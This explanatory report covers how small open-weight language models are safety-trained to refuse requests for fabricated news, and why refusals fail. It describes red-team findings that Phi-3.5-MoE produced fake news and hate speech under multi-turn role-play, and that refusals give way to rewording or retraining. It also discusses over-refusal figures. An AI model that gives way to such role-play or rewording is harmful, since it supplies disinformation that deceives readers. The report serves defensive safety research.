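# Safety fine-tuning of small open-weight language models and its failure to block disinformation

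## What small open-weight models are and how they learn to refuse

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a language model so that it declines harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a laptop or phone, commonly go through it before release. Many will still write a fabricated news story if a user simply asks for one. This section explains how that can happen by describing what such a model computes, what a refusal is, and what the training changes.

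### Parameters, tokens and probabilities

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Gemma 4, Google's current family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's model card (the technical description that accompanies a release). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the probabilities fit the training text.

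In this report, a "small" model is one with up to about 8 billion parameters. The models in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) range from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters.

To produce an answer, software runs the function, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is therefore a product of many small steps:

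P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every token depends on the ones before it, so the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest. An answer will very probably continue as a refusal if it begins with "I can't" and as a headline if it begins with "BREAKING:".

The software usually picks each token partly at random, and a few settings control how much chance is involved. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1.0, a top-k of 64 and a top-p of 0.95. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If the only possible first tokens are one that opens a refusal (probability 0.3) and one that opens a headline (0.7), the software draws them in those proportions at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it squares both numbers and rescales them, which lowers the refusal's probability to about 0.16. Top-k keeps only the 64 likeliest tokens, and top-p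 keeps only the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If the headline opening had a probability of 0.97, top-p would discard the refusal opening, and repeated attempts would never produce it as the first token. Whoever runs the model can therefore make refusals more or less likely without changing the weights.

### What open weights change

Most people use language models as a service. The user's device sends the prompt to a company's server, which processes it and returns the answer, as Oberoi explains in *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (2026). Because requests pass through its server, the company can log them, close accounts, replace the model, or add a guard model (a separate classifier that screens requests or answers).

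With an open-weight model, the company gives all of that up. It publishes the file of parameters, which users download and can run without an internet connection, so the developer doesn't see their prompts. The developer can remove the file from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, but it can't delete the copies users have already downloaded. Google reports in *Gemma 4* that its Gemma models have been downloaded over 400 million times and that other people have built more than 100,000 variants of them. Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 are all released under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that gives the developer no general right to recall a copy. The only safeguard that comes with the file is whatever training put into the weights, which users can retrain.

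Small models can run on modest hardware. A parameter commonly takes up 16 bits, or about 4 after compression, so compressing a model with 3 billion parameters shrinks it from roughly 6 gigabytes to 1.5. LM Studio makes a program for running models at home, and its *Ministral 3* page lists minimum memory requirements that range from 2 gigabytes for the smallest Ministral 3 to 10 for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Small models can also generate text quickly. In *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?*, McCutcheon and Brogly (2025) ran fourteen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on a desktop PC with a high-end gaming graphics card, and the models took an average of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds per headline.

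### The main families

The table lists the model families that matter most for research on refusals. For Phi, OLMo, Granite and SmolLM, it gives the versions that McCutcheon and Brogly tested in 2025. Some of these four families have newer generations.

| Family | Developer | Sizes up to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Google DeepMind | E2B (5.1 billion in all), E4B (8 billion in all) |
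| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 0.8, 2 and 4 billion |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral AI | 3 and 8 billion |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Meta | 1, 3 and 8 billion |
| Phi-3 and Phi-4 | Microsoft | 3.8 billion (the "mini" versions) |
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | 2 and 8 billion |
| SmolLM | Hugging Face | 1.7 billion |

Parameter counts have become ambiguous. The "E" in Gemma's E2B stands for "effective". The model does its main work with 2.3 billion parameters, and the other 2.8 billion are in lookup tables. The ambiguity is greater for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gemma 4's 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, so it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. It still isn't a small model for the purposes of this report, because the total count matters here rather than the active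 count.

The models described as "small" are also getting larger. In August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls it a small language model because compression cuts its memory needs from over 55 gigabytes to under 20. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covers a model with 35 billion parameters that Alibaba released in December for local use.

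Small models aren't always open-weight, either. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember, the smallest of the Muse line, but Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Meta sells access to it through its own platform and cloud providers. For small Meta models with downloadable weights, the older Llamas still seem to be the ones to use.

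### How a base model becomes one that refuses

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, which produces a base model. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, labels its Qwen3.5-4B-Base "pre-trained only" and intends it for further training and research, not for conversation. When a base model receives a request for a fake headline, it continues the text in some plausible way, perhaps with a headline or more requests, because nobody has yet trained it to decline anything.

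Makers of small models often shorten this stage by using a larger model. Mistral AI made the Ministral 3 models by removing parameters from a larger model in steps and training the smaller models to match the output of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. Distillation partly explains how a model with 3 billion parameters can write fluent news prose.

Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an instruction-tuned one, which answers requests instead of continuing them. The training data follows a fixed layout in which special markers separate the user's request from the model's answer. Many models also accept a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The company behind a commercial chatbot writes this message, while users who download a model write their own.

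A refusal is text the model generates, like any other answer, rather than the work of a separate filter. McCutcheon and Brogly detected refusals by searching the output for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "against my programming", which works only because trained refusals tend to sound alike. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports that when testers asked Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual model, for something harmful in another language, it often refused in English. That is what one would expect if a refusal is learned text that certain requests trigger.

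Developers teach models to refuse mainly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens of each refusal become more probable after its request. The training data also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model an answer to move away from as well as one to imitate. The developer takes two answers to one request, such as a refusal and a finished fake article, marks the refusal as preferred, and trains the model to make it more probable relative to the article, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

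Microsoft included safety examples in both stages of training for Phi-3, whose three sizes range from 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. *Recipe for Smaller, Capable Models* says Mistral AI trained Ministral 3 in the same order, first on examples of desired behaviour and then on comparisons of better and worse answers. It also says another language model made the comparisons. This describes Ministral 3's general instruction training, not how much of the data concerned safety.

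Both methods teach refusal through examples, so a developer cannot simply enter a rule such as "no fabricated news." The model also learns to refuse requests similar to the examples, but it sometimes refuses more or fewer of them than the developer intended.

When refusals spread too far, the model turns down harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A high refusal rate therefore proves little by itself, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts and be useless. Developers count refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Microsoft used XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The safe prompts include questions about definitions and historical events. Phi-3-small, with 7 billion parameters, refused 193 of the unsafe prompts but also 66 of the safe ones. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model of the time refused 8 unsafe prompts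 and 2 safe ones.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes a well-known trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The figures mostly support this, but the size of the trade-off varies a lot. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters refused 163 unsafe prompts and only 6 safe ones. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid needless refusals, since users notice them at once. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 mentions low "unjustified refusals" in the same sentence as the safety gains. A satirist, a novelist and a teacher preparing a class on media literacy all have good reasons to ask for a fake headline.

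### Fabricating, repeating and erring

Disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads with intent to deceive. Misinformation is false content regardless of intent, so it also includes false claims shared by people who believe them. Fabricated news is narrower than either and is defined by its form. It presents invented or falsified events as a news headline or article, and becomes disinformation when someone uses it to deceive. It is hard to decide what a model should refuse because a request doesn't reliably reveal the user's intent.

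The literature doesn't always distinguish misinformation from disinformation. McCutcheon and Brogly call the headlines in their study "misinformation" although they explicitly asked for fake ones, and Google DeepMind uses the heading "Misinformation and Misuse" for deliberate misuse.

The common complaint that language models "spread falsehoods" is even looser, because it covers three different things. A model may fabricate on request, as when a user asks for an article about a bank collapse that never happened and the model writes it. It may repeat a myth that was frequent in its training text, as when a user asks in good faith whether a vaccine causes some illness and the model wrongly confirms it. Or it may make a plain error, such as giving the wrong date for a treaty.

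Cleaner training data and access to reliable sources help keep a model from repeating falsehoods or making errors, but they do nothing to prevent fabrication, where the model writes a falsehood because the user wants one. A model with perfect factual knowledge could still write fabricated news, and would probably write it better. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma lists factual accuracy among the model's limitations and, separately, the production of false text among the risks of misuse.

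Microsoft's measurements also show that a model can be more faithful to the facts than another yet less ready to refuse. Its Phi-3 team scored how far answers strayed from information supplied in the prompt, from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). Phi-3-medium scored 0.21 and Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma of the time scored 0.68, but Phi-3-medium refused only 158 of the unsafe XSTest prompts, while Gemma refused 191. Neither measure concerns news, and seven models is a small sample. Only fabrication on request is at issue here.

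### Refusals that never start and refusals that give way

A safety-trained model that writes a fabricated article has failed in one of two ways. In the first, the model declines other harmful requests, but a request for a fake headline doesn't resemble the examples in its safety training closely enough to trigger a refusal, so it answers as it would answer a request for a poem. In the second, the model declines the plain request but complies after an adversarial rewording (a change meant to avoid a refusal), during a longer conversation, or after someone trains the weights further.

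Phi-3.5-MoE illustrates the second failure. Microsoft's testers found that it typically refused direct requests for harmful content but produced fake news, hate speech, and violent and sexual material in response to role-play over several turns. The models that McCutcheon and Brogly tested look more like examples of the first failure, since they almost never refused.

The obvious way to tell the failures apart is to give the developer's original release a plain request. If it complies, it had no effective refusal to lose. The test needs the original release because someone else may have trained the refusals out of any of those hundred thousand Gemma variants. Keeping the request plain is also harder than it sounds. McCutcheon and Brogly told every model in the system message that it was "generating fictional news headlines", and a model that would have refused a plain request might have complied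 with that one.

The right fix depends on how the refusal failed. If the request never triggered a refusal, the developer needs a policy that covers fabricated news and training examples that apply it. If the model refuses a plain request but can be made to give way, more examples of that request will probably help little, and the developer should instead make the existing refusal harder to overcome.

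## Writing the refusal policy and assembling the safety data

Before training a model to refuse requests for fabricated news, a developer needs a refusal policy, which is a written description of the requests the model should refuse. The people who write or label training examples work from this policy. Some parts of it are fairly easy to write. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for help making nerve gas, so refusing all such requests turns away few legitimate users. Rules about fabricated news are harder to write because honest and dishonest users may want the same text.

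### Why intent is a poor dividing line

Suppose a user asks for the headline "Government to freeze savings accounts on Friday". A satirical website could run it, a novelist could use it in a thriller, a teacher could ask a class what is suspicious about it, and a researcher could combine it with several thousand others to train a detector. Someone could also post the same words to start a bank run.

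Researchers nevertheless tend to define fake news by purpose. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), a benchmark of requests for fake news, starts from an existing definition, news articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false, and could mislead readers", and narrows it to cases where a user deliberately gets a model to write a false article. That works for a benchmark because its makers choose a financial, political, social or psychological motive for each request. A released model can assess to some extent whether a claim is false and whether readers might believe it, but it has no direct evidence of the user's intention unless the user reveals it.

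A workable policy therefore has to rely mostly on what is visible in the request. It can check whether the request names a real person or organisation, whether a reader who believed the text would act against their own interests (such as by withdrawing savings or missing a vote), and whether the text would still look like fiction or satire if someone copied it out of the conversation. The user's stated purpose can also count, but probably should count for less, since anyone can type "this is for a novel".

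Guidance written for other kinds of harm works badly for disinformation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI systems. Its instructions to annotators, the people who judge a model's answers, allow characters in a story to say things the model shouldn't say in its own voice. For example, one bank robber may encourage another. That seems right, because writing the scene doesn't commit a robbery. But if a novel contains a fabricated newspaper clipping, a reader can copy the clipping and post it as real news.

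The same instructions include a test of whether an answer goes beyond common knowledge in a way that enables crime or injury. This test works well for bomb-making, where the danger lies in the information, but a false story needs no secret information, and the harm comes from the finished text.

### Five requests and what a policy could decide

A refusal policy could allow satire when the absurdity is in the text itself, and treat other requests labelled satire like requests for any other false report. For example, if a user asks for a satirical headline in which the prime minister declares war on pigeons, the model should write it, because the joke is obvious from the words alone and nobody will act on it. A "satirical" headline saying the prime minister has resigned over a bribe is a harder case, because it is believable, concerns a living person, and is satire only by its label.

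The second user wants a newspaper clipping for a novel, in which the mayor of an invented town disappears. This should also be fine, because Ghosh and colleagues explicitly accept false and damaging claims about fictional characters and about people who have been dead for at least 25 years. If the user names a real, serving mayor, the model could write the clipping with an invented name. The change would matter little to a novelist but would make the clipping nearly useless for deceiving the mayor's voters.

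There is a strong case for refusing to write a news report that a real, named bank has run out of cash, because the report is believable and people who believe it may rush to withdraw their money. The bank's own staff, for example, might want one for a crisis exercise, but the model could offer them a report about an invented bank. A policy has to mention organisations specifically to cover this request, since a ban on defaming people doesn't protect a bank. A ban on fraud might apply if the user planned to profit from the fall in the bank's shares, but such a user has no reason to mention the plan.

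A false polling date, presented as a local news item, is the clearest case of the five. The claim is specific, an official source can confirm or refute it, and a voter who turns up two days late can no longer vote. But to recognize that the date is false, the model has to know the right one. A model with a few billion parameters that runs offline, and whose training ended before the election was called, probably won't. A policy could instead have the model decline to write news items announcing voting dates and direct the user to the election authority. The model would then also refuse a local editor who has the correct date, but that seems acceptable.

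The last user asks for an article about new cycle lanes that is accurate but mentions only the accidents. The model should write this too, because the article fabricates nothing, and campaigners, columnists and lawyers write like this every day. A developer who refused slanted writing would also have to decide which slants were acceptable. One can object that carefully selected facts mislead people as effectively as a lie, and Kaneko and colleagues include one-sidedness in their eight measures of how harmful a fake article is. The model could offer to add the missing side and let the user choose.

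Some developers might prefer a blunter rule, such as refusing to write any false statement in the form of news. This would be easier to explain to annotators, and perhaps easier for a small model to learn, but the model would also refuse the requests about the pigeons and the missing mayor. At the other extreme, a developer could train the model to refuse only election falsehoods and damaging lies about living people, and to allow the bank report. The published hazard lists are closer to this second option.

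### What the hazard lists leave out

AILuminate has twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm, including violent crime, the sexual exploitation of children and self-harm. Another five concern non-physical harm: defamation, hate, breaches of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, and nonviolent crimes such as fraud. The last two are sexual content and specialised advice. None of the twelve covers disinformation in general. In June 2026 MLCommons still gave the number as twelve on its page about the benchmark.

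Two of the categories come close. Defamation covers answers that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, so it would cover the claim about the prime minister's bribe but not the one about the bank's collapse. Specialised advice covers elections along with finance, medicine and law, but Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check only whether an answer contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, and to ignore whether it appears to be true. An answer with the wrong polling date would pass if it suggested checking with the election office, while an answer with the right date would fail without that suggestion. This rule makes sense for careless advice given in good faith, but it offers almost no protection against a user who wants the wrong date. Specialised advice is also one of two "contextual" categories, which anyone applying the standard may switch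 off.

MLCommons may still consider disinformation harmful despite the omission. Ghosh and colleagues describe the physical and nonphysical categories as a minimum for all models everywhere and expect some developers to be stricter. MLCommons's selection criteria may explain part of the gap. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) prioritises hazards that meet at least one of several criteria, one of which is that countries widely recognise the harm as illegal. The paper gives election misinformation as an example of a hazard that qualifies. Fabricated news in general probably wouldn't meet the illegality criterion. Kaneko and colleagues still had 34 regions left after excluding every region with a law specifically against spreading fake news.

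The 2024 version named thirteen hazard categories but tested only seven. Elections and Defamation were among the six it postponed. The next version made elections part of specialised advice.

Meta's guard models use the MLCommons categories with some additions. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page lists fourteen categories, including a separate one for elections, which covers factually incorrect information about "the time, place, or manner of voting". Unlike AILuminate's, this definition depends on whether the information is accurate, so a false polling date is a violation with or without a disclaimer. A false report of a flood or a bank failure still does not clearly fit any category. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* page describes a much smaller guard model, which would suit a laptop better and uses thirteen categories from the same taxonomy.

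A developer can work around this. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page explains that the guard model's prompt can include the full description of each category, which developers may rewrite. They could extend "Elections" or "Defamation" to cover any realistic false news report. But Meta trained the guard model on the original descriptions, so the developer would have to test how well it applied the new one.

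Other projects can lose still more coverage when they borrow from a standard. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) presents a guard model that reduces AILuminate's twelve hazards to a handful of broader classes. Its makers sensibly chose a public standard so that other people could compare and cite their results, but they left out elections and disinformation altogether because that part of the standard "remains unstable". When a category is hard to define, the standard covers it weakly, which gives the next developer a respectable reason to drop it.

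Do-Not-Answer, a set of prompts that models should decline, has two general categories for disinformation, one called "reducing the cost of disinformation campaigns" and another for spreading false or misleading information. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), which presents a Japanese safety dataset, uses the same harm types and matches them with AILuminate's categories, but the two disinformation types appear to have no match.

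The gap matters for training as well as testing, because the hazard categories determine how many prompts are written on each subject. MLCommons had its suppliers provide 1,000 prompts per hazard for each of two sets of 12,000. Defamation got 1,000 prompts in each set, while fabricated news about banks, floods and epidemics had no quota. A developer who used the practice set to find a model's weaknesses might never notice that it writes such news.

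### What licences and model cards add

Usage policies can be much more direct. Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbids people to use the model to deceive others intentionally, giving "the creation or promotion of disinformation" as one example, and lists defamation separately. The policy for Llama 3.2, which includes models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, contains the same disinformation clause, and the licence for those models requires users to follow the policy.

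So Meta forbids its users to make disinformation, but its guard models have no general category for it. This difference is partly reasonable, because the people bound by a licence know what they intend, and a company or court can apply it afterwards with evidence of what they did. A model has to decide whether to comply before it writes anything, with only the request to go on. A developer therefore can't give annotators the licence clause and expect consistent labels.

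Some of the newest small models have no such clause. Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 use the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't list forbidden uses. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reports that Google released earlier versions of Gemma under its own, more restrictive licence.

Model cards and similar documents mostly warn developers about risks, and their loose use of "misinformation" causes practical problems. Google DeepMind's heading for Gemma at least mentions misuse. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Microsoft's entry on "Misinformation" covers models that produce inaccurate information. It recommends telling people they are dealing with an AI system and having the model draw on reliable documents. Microsoft's separate entry on misuse gives fraud, spam and malware as examples. A developer who followed all this advice would get a more accurate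 model, but it could still write the bank report on request.

### How much fabricated news the safety datasets contain

Kaneko and colleagues counted the items about fake news, toxic content, and social bias in seven public datasets. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify each item as related or unrelated to each topic.

| Dataset | Fake news | Social bias | Toxicity | Items in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
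| BeaverTails | 870 (0.26%) | 11,284 (3.38%) | 11,101 (3.32%) | 333,963 |
| hh-rlhf | 407 (0.24%) | 2,830 (1.67%) | 4,535 (2.68%) | 169,352 |
| SafetyBench | 22 (0.19%) | 1,998 (17.47%) | 1,854 (16.21%) | 11,435 |
| collective-alignment | 20 (1.86%) | 13 (1.21%) | 20 (1.86%) | 1,078 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 6 (0.64%) | 5 (0.53%) | 11 (1.17%) | 939 |
| AdvBench | 35 (6.73%) | 2 (0.38%) | 3 (0.58%) | 520 |
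| JBB | 37 (7.40%) | 27 (5.40%) | 34 (6.80%) | 500 |
| All seven | 1,397 (0.27%) | 16,159 (3.12%) | 17,558 (3.39%) | 517,787 |

The last row differs from the published one because Kaneko and colleagues print a total of 417,787 items, but their rows add up to 517,787. Fake news therefore makes up 0.27% of the items, not the 0.33% they report. The mistake doesn't affect their main comparison, because all three categories' percentages use the same wrong total. Toxicity is about thirteen times as common as fake news, and social bias about twelve times.

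Items related to fake news are scarce in hh-rlhf and BeaverTails, which developers use for training and which hold 97% of all the items. A developer who drew 5,000 random items from BeaverTails would expect about 13 related to fake news and 166 related to toxicity. SafetyBench, Do-Not-Answer, AdvBench and JBB are benchmarks, which researchers use mainly to test models. Fake news is more common than toxicity in AdvBench and JBB, so researchers who write attacks on safety training have evidently considered it.

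At least one family of small models, Microsoft's Phi-3, was trained partly on these two sets, after Microsoft replaced some of the answers with new ones from GPT-4 and converted some items into instructions. Better answers don't help with requests that are missing from the data. But Microsoft also wrote its own examples to fix problems that its testers reported, and those testers looked at content about current events. The public counts therefore don't show how much fabricated news was in Phi-3's training data.

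The counts are also not very precise. The "related to" test is broad enough to include both a question about how to recognise fake news and a conversation in which the assistant wrote some, so the 870 items may not all be refusals. GPT-5's mistakes also matter more when a category is rare. If it wrongly labelled one in a thousand unrelated items as related, BeaverTails would gain about 330 false entries, more than a third of its count. Items that GPT-5 missed would make the count too low.

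GPT-5 may have read "fake news" narrowly, since it found only 6 related items among the 939 in Do-Not-Answer, a dataset with entire harm types for disinformation campaigns and misleading information. The counts are probably a rough measure of fabricated news rather than of disinformation as a whole. The hh-rlhf dataset includes many ordinary requests, which lower the share of every kind of harm, so the comparison with toxicity is more informative than the 0.24%.

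Even so, the shortage is probably real, because only a very large error could account for a twelvefold gap. Counting can't establish whether the shortage causes models to comply.

### Why refusals need harmless neighbours

Developers might try to fill the gap with Kaneko and colleagues' data. They wrote about 300,000 requests in 22 languages and set aside 80% of them (roughly 240,000) for training, compared with 1,397 related items in all seven older datasets combined. They restrict access to the prompts because anyone could use them immediately, but an approved developer could presumably pair each one with a refusal.

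Training on this collection alone would probably produce a bad model, because every request in it is harmful. A typical request supplies a real article and asks for a news article based on it, with invented details that contradict the original. After 240,000 such examples, each followed by a refusal, the model could fit the training data just as well by ignoring the part about invented details and refusing whenever someone supplied an article and asked for another one. It could then also refuse a journalist who wants a summary of a press release.

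Suppose 1,000 training requests contain the word "headline", and 950 of them are harmful. A model that refuses every request with that word is right 95% of the time, so training puts only weak pressure on it to find a better rule. If only 500 are harmful, the same rule is right half the time, and the model has to use something else in the request to improve. If the harmless requests also closely resemble the harmful ones, the most useful remaining signal is whatever makes a request harmful under the policy.

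Developers can use these harmless near-matches in both of the usual training methods, SFT and DPO. In SFT, they pair the near-match with a helpful answer. In DPO, they mark a refusal as the preferred answer for the real bank and as the rejected answer for an invented bank in a novel. Developers have to find the best ratio of harmful to harmless examples by experiment, and it may depend on the size of the model.

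### What a balanced set would contain

The most useful unit is a pair of requests that differ in as little as possible apart from the feature that decides the answer.

| Request to refuse | Harmless near-match | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| A news report that a named real bank has run out of cash | The same report about an invented bank, for a novel | Whether the bank exists |
| A local news item that gives a false polling date | A local news item that tells voters where to check the date | Whether the text misleads voters |
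| A realistic report that a living politician took a bribe | An absurd headline about the same politician and a pigeon | Whether readers could believe it |
| A match report rewritten to include quarrels that never happened | A gloomy summary of the real match report | Whether the facts are invented |
| A false report of an outbreak, ready to post | A class handout that marks each false claim in such a report | Whether the text reveals its own falsity |

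Most of the harmful half should be requests that don't explicitly mention fabrication. Kaneko and colleagues' prompts tell the model outright to fabricate, and a model trained only on those might learn to react to words such as "fabricated", which a user can avoid by simply asking for a story. The set would need requests for headlines as well as full articles, and requests to alter a real report as well as to invent one. Checking the examples against the four motives would help keep them varied, since it would be easy to write many political examples and overlook others, such as fake stories about a bank.

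The safety data should also cover more than American politics. Kaneko and colleagues criticize earlier fake-news benchmarks for being largely in English and about the United States. For understandable reasons, their own collection includes only articles from August 2020 to November 2021 and leaves out politically unstable regions, where a false report might do the most damage.

The training answers need as much care as the requests. If a novelist asks for a newspaper clipping that names a real mayor, the answer should explain the problem in a sentence and offer the clipping with an invented name, rather than just say "I can't help with that." For requests that the policy leaves open, the training answer could be a question about where the text will appear. The user may lie in reply, but an honest user can still get help.

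Annotators should independently label some of the same requests before anyone trains on them. If two people who have read the policy disagree about the request involving the prime minister's bribe, the policy is probably too vague, and the model will learn from contradictory examples. MLCommons asks its annotators to flag borderline answers they can't decide on for further review. These cases are a good place to look for gaps in the policy's wording.

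Some requests would probably be for material to train a fake-news detector. A detector needs many realistic fabricated articles with no labels or jokes in the text, and a propagandist needs the same thing. Rewording the policy can't separate the two, so the developer has to choose between refusing researchers and helping propagandists. There is some reason to refuse if the model is open-weight, because a research group can usually retrain its own copy to write the articles. A propagandist can do that too, but it takes more effort than typing a request.

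## Training refusals into a model of a few billion parameters

Once a developer has a refusal policy and a dataset, they run SFT on refusals mixed with ordinary instructions and usually add a round of DPO. They then measure how the model behaves and give it to a red team, a group of people who try to make it misbehave. The developer turns the red team's findings into new training examples and repeats the process. This can work even on a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The hard parts are getting the model to refuse selectively and noticing when a training run that looks successful has changed nothing a user would see.

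### Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

SFT uses pairs of a request and an example answer. For each pair, the training software computes a loss, a number that measures how improbable the example answer currently is under the model:

L_SFT = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the request, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the example answer, P is the model's probability for each token given everything before it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum in brackets is the log-probability of the whole answer. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The software averages the loss over a small batch of examples, changes the parameters slightly to reduce it (one step), and moves on to the next batch.

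If a model would normally write the fake bank report, the opening words of a refusal are improbable and contribute a lot to the loss, so training raises their probability. The same training steps can also make those words more probable after harmless requests, unless the training data contains helpful answers.

Training a model only on refusals can quickly make it refuse harmless requests too. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on Arabic refusals alone. They tested the models on AraSafe, a set of 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts written by people. Llama 3 8B refused 10.4% of the harmless prompts before this training and all of them after ten steps of 32 examples each. Qwen2.5-3B changed more slowly, refusing 82.8% of them after 30 steps.

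Adding helpful answers to the training data made the same models usable again. Zbib and colleagues tried mixes in which refusals made up 5% to 30% of the examples. For each model, they picked the run that refused the fewest harmless prompts while still refusing about 90% of the harmful ones. Four of the five chosen runs used mixes with 5% refusals. The chosen models still refused between 14% and 23% of harmless prompts, which is a lot for a product people use every day.

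The length of training also affects how often a model refuses. ALLaM, an Arabic model with 7 billion parameters, refused 39.9% of harmless prompts after 50 steps on the mix with 30% refusals, but only 19.5% after 200 steps. Its refusals of harmful prompts fell much less, from 98.2% to 92.4%. Llama 3 8B didn't improve this way with longer training, so there is no general rule about when to stop. Developers have to save several versions of the model during training and test each one.

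### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains on a request x with two answers, a preferred one (y⁺) and a rejected one (y⁻). The software first computes a margin:

m = β × {[ln P(y⁺ | x) − ln P₀(y⁺ | x)] − [ln P(y⁻ | x) − ln P₀(y⁻ | x)]}

P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. The first square bracket is therefore the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start, and the second is the change in the rejected answer's. β is a constant, often 0.1, that controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to reach a given margin. With a smaller β, it has to move further. The loss is then

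L_DPO = −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The function σ turns the margin m into a number between 0 and 1. Before training changes the model, m is 0, so σ(m) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31. The gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(m), so it also weakens as the margin grows. This factor falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 3.5.

The margin depends only on changes in probability, so the loss is the same whether the refusal started out likely or almost impossible. The loss also doesn't depend on any answer outside the pair. Either limitation can cause a training run to fail.

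### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes the five stages Microsoft used to fine-tune its Phi-3 models for safety in 2024. The developers first assembled safety data, then mixed it with ordinary data for both SFT and DPO. Next, they measured the safety and general quality of the resulting models and picked candidates for release. A separate red team then tried to get harmful content from these candidates, both by asking directly, as a typical user might, and by trying known ways around safeguards. Finally, the developers used the measurements and the red team's results to identify weaknesses, so that they could collect data to fix them. Microsoft repeated this cycle, which it calls "break-fix", several times because it found that a single round of fine-tuning wasn't enough to find and fix a realistic range of problems.

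Microsoft used public data such as hh-rlhf and BeaverTails, along with in-house datasets it wrote after the red team's reports. The developers used each dataset for SFT or DPO, depending on where it worked better. The red team chose its subjects independently, so its tests weren't limited to the kinds of harm the training data covered.

Microsoft gave the red team's prompts to the models before and after several rounds, and harmful answers fell by 75% on average. But the developers had written training data to fix problems that the same red team had found, so the figure partly measures how well they repaired known faults and is weaker evidence about requests the red team hadn't tried. It also averages over several kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how much fabricated news declined. The starting rates were unusually high because the red team had designed its prompts to produce harmful answers.

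The smallest model, Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, refused 75.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest (150 of 200) and 23.2% of the safe ones (58 of 250). Microsoft's earlier Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, refused only three unsafe prompts and one safe one. Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini and about half as many of the safe ones.

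In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5, which added multilingual abilities. The original red team had worked only in English. For Phi-3.5, fluent speakers also tested by hand in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but they tested the larger mixture-of-experts version, not the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini. Microsoft tested the mini version with XSafety, a set of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language. Phi-3.5-mini refused 88.1% of the prompts in German, 69.1% in Chinese and 60.0% in Japanese.

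### Three failed attempts with DPO

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of DPO, and developers seldom publish failed training runs. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), of Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, are an exception. Their paper, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. After SFT on 291,223 ordinary instructions, the model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful test requests.

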